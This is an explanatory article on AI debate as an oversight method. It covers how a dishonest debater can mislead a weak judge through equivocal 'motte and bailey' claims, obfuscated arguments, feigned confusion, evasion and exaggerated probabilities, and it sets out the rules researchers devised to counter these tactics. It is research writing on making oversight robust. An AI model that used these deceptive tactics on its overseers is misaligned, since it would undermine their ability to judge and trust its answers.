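# Obfuscated arguments and ambiguous claims in AI debate

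## How AI debate works and how a false claim can survive it

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose answers are too hard for their supervisors to check. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, either a person or a weaker model, who knows less than either debater. The debate is zero-sum. Proponents hope that each debater, in trying to win, will expose the other's errors, so that the judge can tell which side is right even on questions the judge could not have answered alone.

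Developers need such a method because of how they train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) warns that when raters cannot do this, training produces models that sound truthful whether or not they are. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at OpenAI in late 2019, compares the situation to paying a physicist according to how good their answers look to a layperson, which would reward lazy and wrong answers quite well.

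Scalable oversight is the problem of how people can supervise a system more able than themselves. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI agent that hands in a finished social science study. The agent made many small decisions in the study, and one may have been to calculate hundreds of subgroup statistics and report the most surprising. The finished paper may show no trace of this, but someone still has to decide whether the agent did good work.

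### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game between two debaters. Both see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Because the game is zero-sum, each debater does best by maximising its own chance of winning. The scheme depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. The paper treats whether that is true in any given setting as an empirical question.

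In one example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may feel sure of Bali after Bob's opening and sure of Alaska after Alice's objection, each time without knowing the next fact. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns.

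Neither debater lists everything that bears on the choice. If Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. The full case for the best destination would be an enormous tree of points, replies and replies to replies, and a debate follows one path down it. If both debaters choose their strongest move at every turn, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur who can only count the score can learn from one game of Go between two masters which of them is probably better. This works only if the honest debater, who truthfully defends the better answer, can steer the debate to the point where the other side's case is wrong.

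### What the formal result showed

Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a theorem from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Such a judge can solve problems in the class P by itself, and problems in the class NP if one adviser gives it a solution to check. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check even when it was hard to find.

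With two debaters, the judge's verdict depends on whether Alice can make a statement *x* for which the judge rules in her favor whatever reply *y* Bob makes. This is written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where *q* is the question and H is the judge. Each further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for all" (∀). If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

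Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can do this. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2^100, a number of about 31 digits. Alice states a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts is also false, and Bob points to a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about a hundred rounds, they are disagreeing about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test whether that number is prime. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob cannot win.

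*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) later showed that if a circuit of *s* logic gates computes the answer, the judge has to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. For a circuit of about a million gates, that comes to 23 bits. Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that gate.

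Both results give the debaters unlimited computing power. This matters because Bob has to know which half-count or gate is wrong, and to be certain he may have to redo the entire calculation. Irving and colleagues described their complexity results as analogies and did not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. The hope was that capable models would have internal shortcuts to the same knowledge. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano eventually judged this hope too optimistic. In their view, if the honest debater's computing power is limited, a judge can trust roughly only those conclusions which that amount of computing could verify.

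Prime counting is also an easy case because nobody can dispute what Alice's numbers mean. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, contrast questions such as the solution of a set of equations, where the most convincing answer is the correct one, with questions such as which immigration policy is more beneficial, where a compelling lie may win. In their simplest model, the debaters cannot lie and take turns revealing features of the world to a judge who reasons perfectly. An honest debater can always lead the judge to the correct answer if that answer depends on no more features than each debater has turns, because the honest debater can reveal them all. With fewer turns, that guarantee disappears, and a debater may mislead the judge by choosing which truths to tell.

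### Training, one-off debates and consultancy

In the 2018 proposal, debate is a way to train models. A model argues against a copy of itself many times, and the judge's verdicts serve as the reward. After training, the user can take the model's opening answer without running a debate. A lie that wins during training therefore does more damage than one wrong verdict, because it rewards the model for lying.

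People can also use a single debate to help them decide a question. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studies this use by having people judge claims about COVID-19 after reading arguments from AI debaters on both sides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes a related distinction between teaching a model to give right answers and checking that an already trained model gives them.

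Debate can be used to train models or run between models without that training, and evidence about one use carries over only loosely to the other. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) note in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the theory predicts accurate supervision only once the debaters' training on the judge's verdicts has converged. Their experiments used models without this training as a stand-in for trained debaters. Other researchers do train models this way, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026; RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback).

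Experimenters usually test whether the opponent adds anything by comparing debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for one answer, right or wrong. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, and told their consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy also resembles ordinary chatbot use, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens its judge to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

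The comparison between debate and consultancy is less demanding than it looks, because a consultant told to defend an answer it would not have endorsed can be an artificially weak rival. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes this objection, and Kenton and colleagues largely accept it. In open consultancy, the consultant picks its own answer, which seems fairer. When an experiment finds that debate beats consultancy, it is worth checking which kind of consultancy was used.

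### A claim that changes its meaning

A dishonest debater defends a worse answer by whatever means work. When Barnes and colleagues ran debates between people on physics problems, one tactic they saw was the use of an ambiguous claim. The dishonest debater argues for a conclusion Y by claiming that X is true and that X implies Y. But X can reasonably be read as X1, which is true but does not imply Y, or as X2, which would imply Y but is false. If the opponent disputes that X is true, the debater claims to have meant X1. If the opponent disputes that X implies Y, the debater claims to have meant X2. Each defence is sound on its own, but no single reading of X supports both.

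A bad argument can survive questioning if an ambiguous phrase changes meaning between answers. Suppose an estate agent says, "The flat is five minutes from the station, so you won't need a car." If you ask whether it is really five minutes away, the agent says yes, by car. If you then ask whether that is near enough to live without a car, the agent says yes, because anybody can manage a five-minute walk.

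Equivocation is using one meaning of a claim to defend it and another to draw a conclusion from it. Barnes and colleagues liken this to the "motte and bailey", a term from Shackel's *The vacuity of postmodernist methodology* (2005). In a medieval castle of that type, the bailey is pleasant land that is hard to defend, and the motte is a dank tower where the owners retreat when attacked. In this comparison, X1 is the motte and X2 is the bailey.

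Shackel later objected to treating the two as the same in a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. A motte-and-bailey doctrine is a set of propositions whose followers can retreat from the bold ones to the safe ones without changing the meaning of any word. The debater's trick is closer to what he calls a Troll's Truism, an ambiguous statement that makes an exciting falsehood seem credible because it can also be read as a trivial truth. His example is "morality is socially constructed", which is radical if it is about morality itself but trivial if it is about people's beliefs about right and wrong. Slate Star Codex, a blog that helped popularise the motte-and-bailey metaphor, gives a similar example, "reality is socially constructed", in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014).

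If a claim has only two possible meanings, the honest debater can ask which one the opponent meant, and Barnes and colleagues thought this simple case need not be a problem. Ambiguity is harder to handle when a claim has more meanings than can be explained in the text the judge reads, which in their debates was limited to 250 characters per argument. If every clarification short enough to fit still leaves two meanings open, the dishonest debater can keep switching between them. The judge cannot simply rule against whoever speaks ambiguously, because honest debaters inevitably do so too.

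The 2018 paper's one experiment gives a rough idea of how much a liar gains from not having to commit to one answer. Two AI players, one honest and one lying, saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels, six in all, to an image classifier that acted as judge. When the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the figure fell to 74.4%. This is only an analogy for ambiguity in language, because pixels do not have second meanings.

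People often use "ambiguous" for claims that are merely vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) contrasts "bat", which has separate meanings, with "is bald", which has one meaning but no sharp boundary. In the encyclopedia's entry on vagueness, a man 1.8 metres in height is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and no investigation will settle the matter. The difference between ambiguity and vagueness affects what an honest debater should do. Asking "On foot or by car?" clears up the agent's "five minutes". If the agent had said "close to the station", asking which meaning was intended would not have helped, and somebody would have had to set a distance.

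A claim can also be general without being ambiguous or vague. "Aunt" has a single meaning, though it does not specify whether an aunt is the mother's sister or the father's. The distinction matters because a dishonest debater can accuse an honest one of ambiguity merely for leaving out a detail. It is sometimes hard to tell whether a word is ambiguous or general. In *Smith v. United States*, the dispute was whether a law against using a firearm in a crime covered trading the gun for drugs, and one could say that "use" has two meanings there or one broad one.

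### An error that nobody can find

A false conclusion can also survive when every word in the argument has a fixed meaning. Suppose a shop's tax return reports a loss based on 4,000 receipts. An accountant who knows the trade is sure that the shop made a profit, so some of the receipts must be wrong, but neither she nor the accountant who prepared the return can say which. If two large receipts are false, an inspector who checks 20 at random has about a 1% chance of finding either. The inspector, who does not know the trade, hears one accountant say that everything checked so far is in order and the other insist that there is a mistake somewhere.

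Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, meaning one that contains an error neither debater can locate with reasonable effort, even if both know that the conclusion is false. Barnes had run into one while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. An argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, implied that they differed, and as the honest debater she could not find the flaw in it. Such arguments are dangerous because honest ones can look the same. A debater can also object that a long, correct argument in which every step matters probably contains a mistake somewhere.

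How much Bob has to check depends on how the argument is structured. Li and colleagues imagine a claim that holds if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of the 99 papers, and Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by checking one of her cited papers at random. If she says that exactly 50 do, a single misdescribed paper is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it.

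Ambiguous claims and obfuscated arguments can look alike to the judge, because in both cases the honest debater protests that something is wrong but cannot identify what. They need different remedies. Asking what a statement meant exposes an ambiguous claim, but a debater using an obfuscated argument can answer every such question consistently while the false step stays hidden. Barnes and Christiano listed cross-examination (putting questions to a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement) as a remedy for ambiguity, but had none for obfuscated arguments. Theorists have since devised rules that defeat obfuscated arguments for certain kinds of problem. Those rules assume that the judge has one fixed yes-or-no answer to each smaller claim, and an ambiguous claim has no such answer. For any proposed debate rule, it therefore matters which of these failures it stops, and whether the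 evidence that it does so comes from a proof, from debates between people, or from models trained to win.

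## Wording the question and requiring precise claims

In 2019 and 2020, Barnes, Christiano and others at OpenAI ran debates between people to find rules under which the honest side wins. Two debaters who understood a physics problem well, one honest and one dishonest, stood in for highly capable AI systems. The judge knew much less physics and had at most ten minutes to read the debate and pick a side. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick correctly more than 90% of the time.

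The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because the cube displaces its own weight of water, the air weighs almost nothing, and the meltwater fills the space that the cube took up below the surface. The team also tried questions about a text that the debaters could read in full but the judge could see only in quotations. They settled on physics partly because its concepts confuse people who have not studied it, and debate would have to cope with that confusion on any hard subject.

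Judges had to reason well without already knowing the answer. Barnes and Christiano describe a screening test that the team introduced because workers hired online tended to rush. To pass, people had to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics condition excluded anyone likely to solve the debate problem unaided.

The team first planned to collect many verdicts and compare judges' accuracy with two baselines: their accuracy before reading anything, and their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the correct or an incorrect answer. They dropped this plan when even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably find the right answer. The team wanted dishonesty to be at a clear disadvantage, which a small statistical difference would not have shown.

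The team ran debates, worked out how the dishonest side had succeeded, wrote a rule to prevent it and tried again. When a rule seemed to work, they planned to test it with harder questions, outside opponents or a bounty. *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, an August 2020 call for volunteers, sought people who were good at physics and deception and believed that a dishonest strategy should win. This method finds faults quickly but produces little quantitative data. When the team reported that a rule seemed to help, they were relying mostly on their own impressions of a handful of debates.

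### Choosing a question that has an answer

Barnes and colleagues looked for questions with six properties:

1. Smart, attentive judges often get the answer wrong, but debaters reliably get it right.
2. The experimenters understand the problem well enough to follow which claims are correct.
3. No simple, knock-down argument settles it.
4. It needs little formal mathematics.
5. The debaters know the answer because they understand the problem, and not just because somebody has observed what happens.
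6. To anyone who understands the problem, one answer is clearly right.

A question about slinkies failed because neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a compelling explanation for the answer, even though videos show what the toy does. Several other promising questions turned out to be underspecified. The team noticed this only when they tried to build a case for the wrong answer and found the case quite reasonable. Writing the best possible case for each answer is therefore a useful check before running a debate.

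Many questions that people care about would fail these tests. A commenter on the writeup gave the example "Are viruses alive?", which has no correct answer as long as the definition of life is vague. People can drop that question once they understand why it is hard. But as the commenter pointed out, someone asking whether action A or action B is right still has to choose, even if "right" is as vague as "alive".

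Asking whether a claim is true can also cause problems unrelated to the facts in dispute. Barnes and Christiano mention the sentence "The King of France is bald". France has no king, and philosophers disagree about whether that makes the sentence false or neither true nor false. The team therefore asked judges which of two answers to a question was better. A judge can prefer "France has no king" to "Yes, he is bald" without a theory of truth, and can prefer a good approximation to a bad one even though neither is exactly true. However, "better" is ambiguous. The 2019 rules asked which position was more "accurate and helpful", but the more accurate answer is sometimes less helpful.

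Kovařík and Carey treat the question and the permitted answers as parts of the debate's design. A designer may allow only "yes" and "no", or may ask for a number and measure how far it is from the truth. They also note that the designer, the person who picks the question and the judge may be three different people and may understand the question differently.

To settle what a question meant, the OpenAI team added a "question-definer". Debaters could ask this person about the wording of the original problem, and the definer's answers were final. The definer knew about as much physics as the judge and could read other problems from the same book to see what simplifications its author usually made. The definer did not see the debate or the answer to the problem, so they could not easily favor one side.

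Barnes and Christiano thought arguments about wording were mostly an artefact of their experiment, because they had taken the questions from a book. But users of a real system will ask ambiguous questions too. In a comment on the earlier writeup, a member of the team suggested defining a question by how its writer would have explained it at the time. The commenter was fairly happy with this for questions that debaters write during a debate, but less sure about the question that starts it. Someone who asks for the healthiest diet may never have considered whether cost matters, and it is unclear whether a question's meaning should include things its writer did not know or had not thought about.

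Models can help narrow a question. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a prompt for finding the specific facts on which a disagreement depends. The model scripts an argument between two forecasters who give different probabilities and get more specific over three or four exchanges. It then writes each underlying disagreement as a neutral question with two contradictory answers. This format suits debate because at most one answer can be right if the question has a definite meaning. But the question may still be ambiguous. One person can say that the estate agent's flat is five minutes from the station, another can deny it, and both may be right.

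### Evasion in free-text debates

The team began with free-text debates, in which the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters. The honest debater often could not steer the debate to the flaw in the other side's case, because the dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it or complain that it was too vague to answer. Judges struggled to track which objections a debater had addressed. Often both sides repeated their most convincing point in slightly different words.

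In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. This was a good question because an air bubble is an extreme case of uneven density. The dishonest debater asked in reply what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density stayed constant, then asked the honest debater to justify an earlier answer. According to Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater was feigning confusion to stall, and asked for the justification to try to take control of the debate.

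That reply looks quite reasonable to a judge who knows little physics. An honest debater might also ask whether the overall density stays constant, so a rule against answering a question with a question would punish honest debaters too.

Researchers who study politicians' answers face a similar difficulty. In SemEval-2026 Task 6, a competition to classify answers from US presidential interviews, refusing to answer, claiming ignorance and asking for clarification all count as clear non-replies. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) lists dodging, deflection and half-answers separately as "ambivalent". *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) cites research in which politicians gave clear replies to only 39–46% of questions in televised interviews.

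Software can detect much of this. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports a macro-F1 score of 0.85 (out of 1, with each category weighted equally) for sorting politicians' answers into clear replies, ambivalent replies and non-replies, which placed it third of 41. A similar program could flag unanswered questions for a debate judge, but it could not determine whether a debater who asked for clarification needed it. A debater trained against the classifier would also be trying to fool it, unlike the politicians.

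In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Barnes said that a judge could not see through evasion just by being more careful. If two physicists each claim to have found a flaw in the other's argument, and you do not understand the problem at all, close reading will not tell you which flaw to look into. The debaters know which flaw is real, so Barnes wanted rules that use their knowledge.

Other researchers have tried to prevent evasion by instructing the judge or the debaters. The judging rules in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) treat unanswered arguments as conceded and penalize debaters for shifting their position. The debaters in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* lost points for making unsupported claims or misrepresenting evidence and gained points for answering the judge's questions well.

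Such rules are easy to add, but they work only if the judge notices the violation. Treating every unanswered argument as conceded also gives a dishonest debater a reason to make more arguments than anyone can answer. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* describes how many speakers in American policy debate, a competitive format for schools and universities, read at about 300 words a minute to fit in as many arguments as possible.

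Some instructions may encourage evasion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the researchers told AI debaters that winning was the main objective and did not allow them to concede or abandon the statement they had to defend. A debater defending a false statement under these rules has a good reason to change what the statement means.

A dishonest debater could also control how the judge thought about the question. Often the dishonest case broke the question down in the wrong way and made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. The honest debater seemed to do worse when they could only attack this case than when they made a positive case of their own. The OpenAI team therefore had both debaters write at the same time, each presenting their own case and attacking the other's. Requiring more precise claims would not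 have solved this problem, since a misleading case can consist entirely of precise, true claims.

### Ways of making claims precise

The team then replaced free text with short, structured claims. In each round, a debater supports a position with two to four claims. The position and claims can total at most 250 characters, or about 40 words. Each side gets another 250 characters for objections, and one disputed objection becomes the topic of the next round. This format made it much easier for the judge to see what each side had said and which objections were still open. But it also made ambiguity worse, because it is hard to describe an unfamiliar concept precisely in so few words. When the honest debater tried to pin down a specific claim, the dishonest one could often still reinterpret it.

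Debaters could save space by numbering a piece of text and referring back to it. For example, after writing "{the ice below the waterline}=(3)", a debater could write "(3)", and the judge could trust that it stood for exactly those words. Fixed references stop a debater from quietly rewording an earlier claim, but a debater can still give the same words a new meaning, and any ambiguity in the original text will reappear wherever a debater uses the number.

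Verified quotations provide a similar guarantee for evidence. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, debaters argued about a story that the judge could not read, and the judge could see which of their quotations came from it. Debaters therefore cannot pass off an invented line as a real one, but they can still quote out of context.

Quotations also affect what an experiment measures. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate can beat consultancy in this setting by giving the judge evidence from the hidden text. If the honest debater wins by quoting the one decisive sentence, the judge has learned a useful fact, but the win is weak evidence that debate would help a judge spot a bad inference when both sides have the same facts.

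Debaters can also define their terms. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) presents a system in which AI agents state their positions as numbered definitions, assumptions, pieces of evidence and claims. Each item has a strength between 0 and 1, and none can be stronger than the weakest item it depends on. If an agent lowers the strength of a definition from 0.9 to 0.4 under attack, every claim that rests on it drops to 0.4 or less, which penalizes the agent for building a case on a weak definition.

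The system's formula for the strength of an agent's overall thesis could also reward a dishonest debater for padding. It multiplies the average strength of the agent's claims by *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of claims. A single claim with a strength of 1 therefore gives a thesis strength of 0.5, while four claims with a strength of 0.7 each give 0.56. Giovannelli and Kent intended this to reward broader positions. Their experiments examined how agents' beliefs change under different value systems, so they do not show whether explicit definitions would stop a debater from equivocating. Definitions also contain words that may themselves need defining, and reading each definition takes some of the judge's time.

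Barnes considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might want to use. She told AXRP that this proved unworkable. An argument can go in too many directions, and an opponent can always look for a question the list doesn't answer.

Policy debate has a milder version of this rule. Speakers present their arguments in opening speeches and may not introduce new ones in rebuttals. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, recommends this to stop AI critics from saving their best point for the last turn, when nobody can reply. In the comments, a researcher who works on debate pointed out that if both sides must write out their entire case at the start, debate can only deal with cases short enough to write out, and loses the advantage of following a single path through a much larger one.

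### Stating probabilities

Debaters are often uncertain, and an honest one should be able to say so. But the judge then needs a sensible way to compare two probabilities. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim with a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Training debaters to win as often as possible under this rule would teach them to overstate their confidence.

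Barnes and Christiano's solution was a proper scoring rule, which is a way of scoring probabilities so that people get the best score on average by stating what they really believe. Under the logarithmic rule, a debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. In the example, there are two possibilities:

- If the claim is true, the dishonest debater comes out ahead by ln(0.9999/0.98) ≈ 0.020.
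- If the claim is false, the honest debater comes out ahead by ln(0.02/0.0001) ≈ 5.298.

The honest debater's average lead is therefore 0.02 × 5.298 − 0.98 × 0.020 ≈ 0.086 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Compared with honesty, exaggerating gains 0.020 nats 49 times out of 50 but loses 5.298 nats the other time.

This works well in training, where the average over many debates matters, but it is less helpful to someone who runs a single debate. Even with ten independent claims like this one, there is about an 82% chance that all of them are true and the debater who exaggerated finishes ahead.

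The rule also requires a way to check whether the claim is true. In a debate, that usually means asking the judge, and people are bad at telling very high probabilities apart. Barnes and Christiano found that when they split an honest argument into small claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a claim to favor the honest side. They thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge.

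Suppose the honest debater says 99.9%, the dishonest debater says 96%, and the score depends on how likely the judge thinks the claim is. The honest debater scores about 0.04 higher than the dishonest debater if the claim is true and about 3.69 lower if it is false, so the judge has to be about 98.9% sure of the claim for the honest debater to win. If a layperson judging a correct claim about buoyancy is only 95% sure of it, the dishonest debater wins.

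Separate probabilities can also mislead the judge when claims depend on one another. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that if A and B are both true, the honest answer is wrong. The honest debater is sure that at least one of them is false but does not know which. If the honest debater gives each a probability of 50%, the judge may multiply the two and conclude that there is a 25% chance both are true. Barnes and Christiano's rules let the honest debater say instead that A has a 50% chance of being true, and that B is certainly false if A is true.

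A language model's stated probabilities may not mean much. Giovannelli and Kent cite evidence that models become more confident as a debate goes on instead of becoming better calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. Training with a proper scoring rule should counteract this growing confidence, but many experiments use models without such training. Adding a probability to an unclear claim also doesn't make the claim easier to check, as in "there is a 98% chance that the flat is close to the station."

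### When one wording is more precise than another

In 1953, the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess proposed a test for whether one wording is more precise than another, which Radler quotes in *Arne Naess' Meta-Philosophy*. A wording *a* is more precise than a wording *b* if every interpretation of *a* is also an interpretation of *b*, but *b* has at least one interpretation that *a* does not. Naess also required *a* to have at least one interpretation, because otherwise a meaningless wording would count as more precise than any meaningful one. If I(*a*) is the set of interpretations of *a*, the test is ∅ ≠ I(*a*) ⊊ I(*b*).

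By this test, "The flat is a five-minute walk from the station" is more precise than "The flat is five minutes from the station", because it rules out driving and adds no new meaning. "The flat is five minutes from the station by the usual route" sounds more careful but fails the test, because it could still refer to walking or driving, and it is now also unclear whose usual route is meant.

Naess and Gullvåg (1996), in *Vagueness and Ambiguity*, count only plausible interpretations, meaning those that match the way many people would use the words in many situations. Naess studied this by asking people in questionnaires whether two statements meant the same to them. Precision therefore depends on the audience. A term with one meaning to physicists may have several to a layperson, and in a debate the judge's interpretations matter as well as the debaters'.

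A wording that passes the ambiguity test can still be vague, and adding detail does not necessarily make it less so. Naess and Gullvåg compare "There is a man at the door" with "There is a tall bald man at the door". The longer sentence is more specific but arguably more vague, since the man may be a borderline case of baldness. A debater can add many such details without making a claim more precise.

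Naess and Gullvåg also describe pseudo-agreement, in which two people accept the same sentence but understand it differently. This is a problem for the OpenAI rules, which let the judge treat a claim as true if both debaters agreed with it. An honest debater might accept that the flat is five minutes from the station, meaning by car. The judge could then treat the claim as true, and the dishonest debater could use it to argue that the buyer can walk to the station.

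Making a claim more precise has no natural end. Naess and Gullvåg point out that "The Earth is surrounded by a field of gravitation" may seem to have a single meaning until someone asks exactly what "gravitation" means. Radler suggests the slogan "Be precise, but not too precise". For a debate, a claim is precise enough when all its remaining meanings would lead to the same verdict.

### Why the judge cannot simply penalise ambiguity

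A judge who ruled against every ambiguous claim would punish honest debaters too. In the iceberg debates, even "weight" could mean mass times gravity or the force with which the iceberg presses down. The two differ slightly because the surrounding air holds the iceberg up a little. A dishonest debater could find a second meaning like this in almost any honest claim and win on that basis.

The OpenAI team instead told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so any debater who had clearly lied or misled them should lose. Looking for evidence of a lie can be much easier than weighing two complete arguments. But an ambiguous sentence is not evidence of a lie, since an honest debater could easily have written it, so the judge would need to see the debater equivocate.

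An honest debater cannot always remove an ambiguity by explaining more. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a long computation on a machine whose memory holds more information than the entire debate transcript. Any description of the memory short enough for the judge will fit a huge number of states. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that state X leads to state Y, which leads to state Z, and gives only a short description of each. Many versions of Y may follow from some version of X, and many others may lead to some version of Z, even if no version does both. The claim is then false, but the honest debater cannot find the wrong step by asking a manageable number of questions.

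The same problem arose in the physics debates, with far simpler concepts. The displacement "due to the iceberg" might or might not include the space taken up by the air bubble, and the answer could depend on which was meant. The honest debater had about 40 words to explain this to a layperson and make the rest of the argument.

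## Breaking a claim into parts and choosing which part to dispute

An argument of about 40 words can be enough if the debaters do not have to settle the whole question at once. In recursive debate, each round after the first addresses one objection from the previous round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

### How a round works

Under the 2019 rules of Barnes and colleagues, a round starts with a claim and an objection to it, and goes as follows:

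1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. Each supports their own position with two to four subclaims, within 250 characters.
2. Each debater lists objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters. An objection can target one subclaim or the way the subclaims fit together.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument. To challenge an objection is to stake the debate on it.
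4. One of the challenged objections becomes the topic of the next round.

The debate ends when no challenged objections remain or when it reaches a fixed number of rounds. The judge can look at earlier rounds for context but decides only whether the last claim is better with or without the objection to it.

Barnes and colleagues did not settle who should choose the next topic. In the meantime they let the dishonest debater choose, as a conservative assumption.

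In one example, a small version of the prime-counting debate, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20 (there are eight) and that five of them are no greater than 10. The honest debater objects that only four are. After one more round, the dispute is about the numbers between 5 and 10.

If every claim rests on four subclaims, five rounds of splitting produce 4⁵ = 1,024 small claims, and the judge has to rule on only one of them. But the honest debater has to know which subclaim to dispute, and in some arguments the error is too well hidden for the debater to locate.

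An honest argument also has to hold up when the dishonest debater chooses which part to dispute. Barnes and Christiano drew trees of honest arguments about physics problems, some of which had around 30 claims before they were half finished. In one tree, the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on a particular subclaim, because the tree's author had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. The honest debater would have needed to rebuild that part of the argument. If a judge has a 1% chance of getting any one subclaim wrong, a dishonest debater who can predict the judge's mistakes and choose among 30 subclaims has about a 26% chance of finding one that wins the debate.

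### What the judge can infer from a concession

If a debate ended because nobody challenged the remaining objections, Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted any conceded objection after hearing it debated. They also told judges to assume that there were no obvious good objections to the other claims.

Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that these instructions were wrong. Suppose an honest debater has a 90% chance of winning after conceding an objection and an 85% chance of defeating it in another round, so conceding is the better choice. The judge then assumes that the objection was probably sound, although it would have failed 85% of the time. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from raising any objection that has a better chance than that, so many objections will be weak. The judge should base inferences on how the debaters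 choose their objections and concessions, and the debaters base those choices on what they expect the judge to infer.

### True subclaims that mislead together

A dishonest debater can avoid losing on any subclaim by making only true ones. Suppose an estate agent says that a flat is five minutes from the station by car, that trains run every ten minutes and that the owner sold her car last year. Together, these facts suggest that a buyer could live there without a car, but the owner may have sold hers because she was moving abroad. An opponent who has to dispute one of the three statements will lose.

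To solve this, Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round: given all the answers in this round, which answer to the main question is better? They called this a meta-debate. The honest debater can accept all three of the agent's statements and make the next round about whether those statements show that a buyer needs no car.

Fact-checkers have the same problem when they split a text into separate claims. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which John and Marilyn had a fight and broke up. If John had decided to leave before the fight, an account that implies otherwise is misleading, even if it is literally compatible with the facts. A fact-checker who checked the fight and the breakup separately would find nothing wrong. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, warns that splitting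 a text can preserve its truth without preserving what it implies.

The extra question requires the judge to decide how well several facts support a conclusion. Recursive debate is supposed to spare the judge such broad judgements, although the debaters can split this question into parts too. The extra question also does not stop a debater from using a term in one sense in a round about a subclaim and in another sense in a round about what that subclaim supports.

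### Paying for another round

A debate can also keep returning to the same question. Suppose a coin flip decides who chooses each topic, and the dishonest debater always chooses the original question. If the honest debater needs ten choices in a row to reach something the judge can decide, the debate will take 2¹¹ − 2 = 2,046 rounds on average. A limit on the number of rounds would end it sooner, but the judge might then have to rule on a claim that is still too hard.

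Barnes and Christiano therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic, so a debater who expects to gain nothing from another round has no reason to ask for one. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to give up the points. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater chooses. If both are, one is picked at random to choose.

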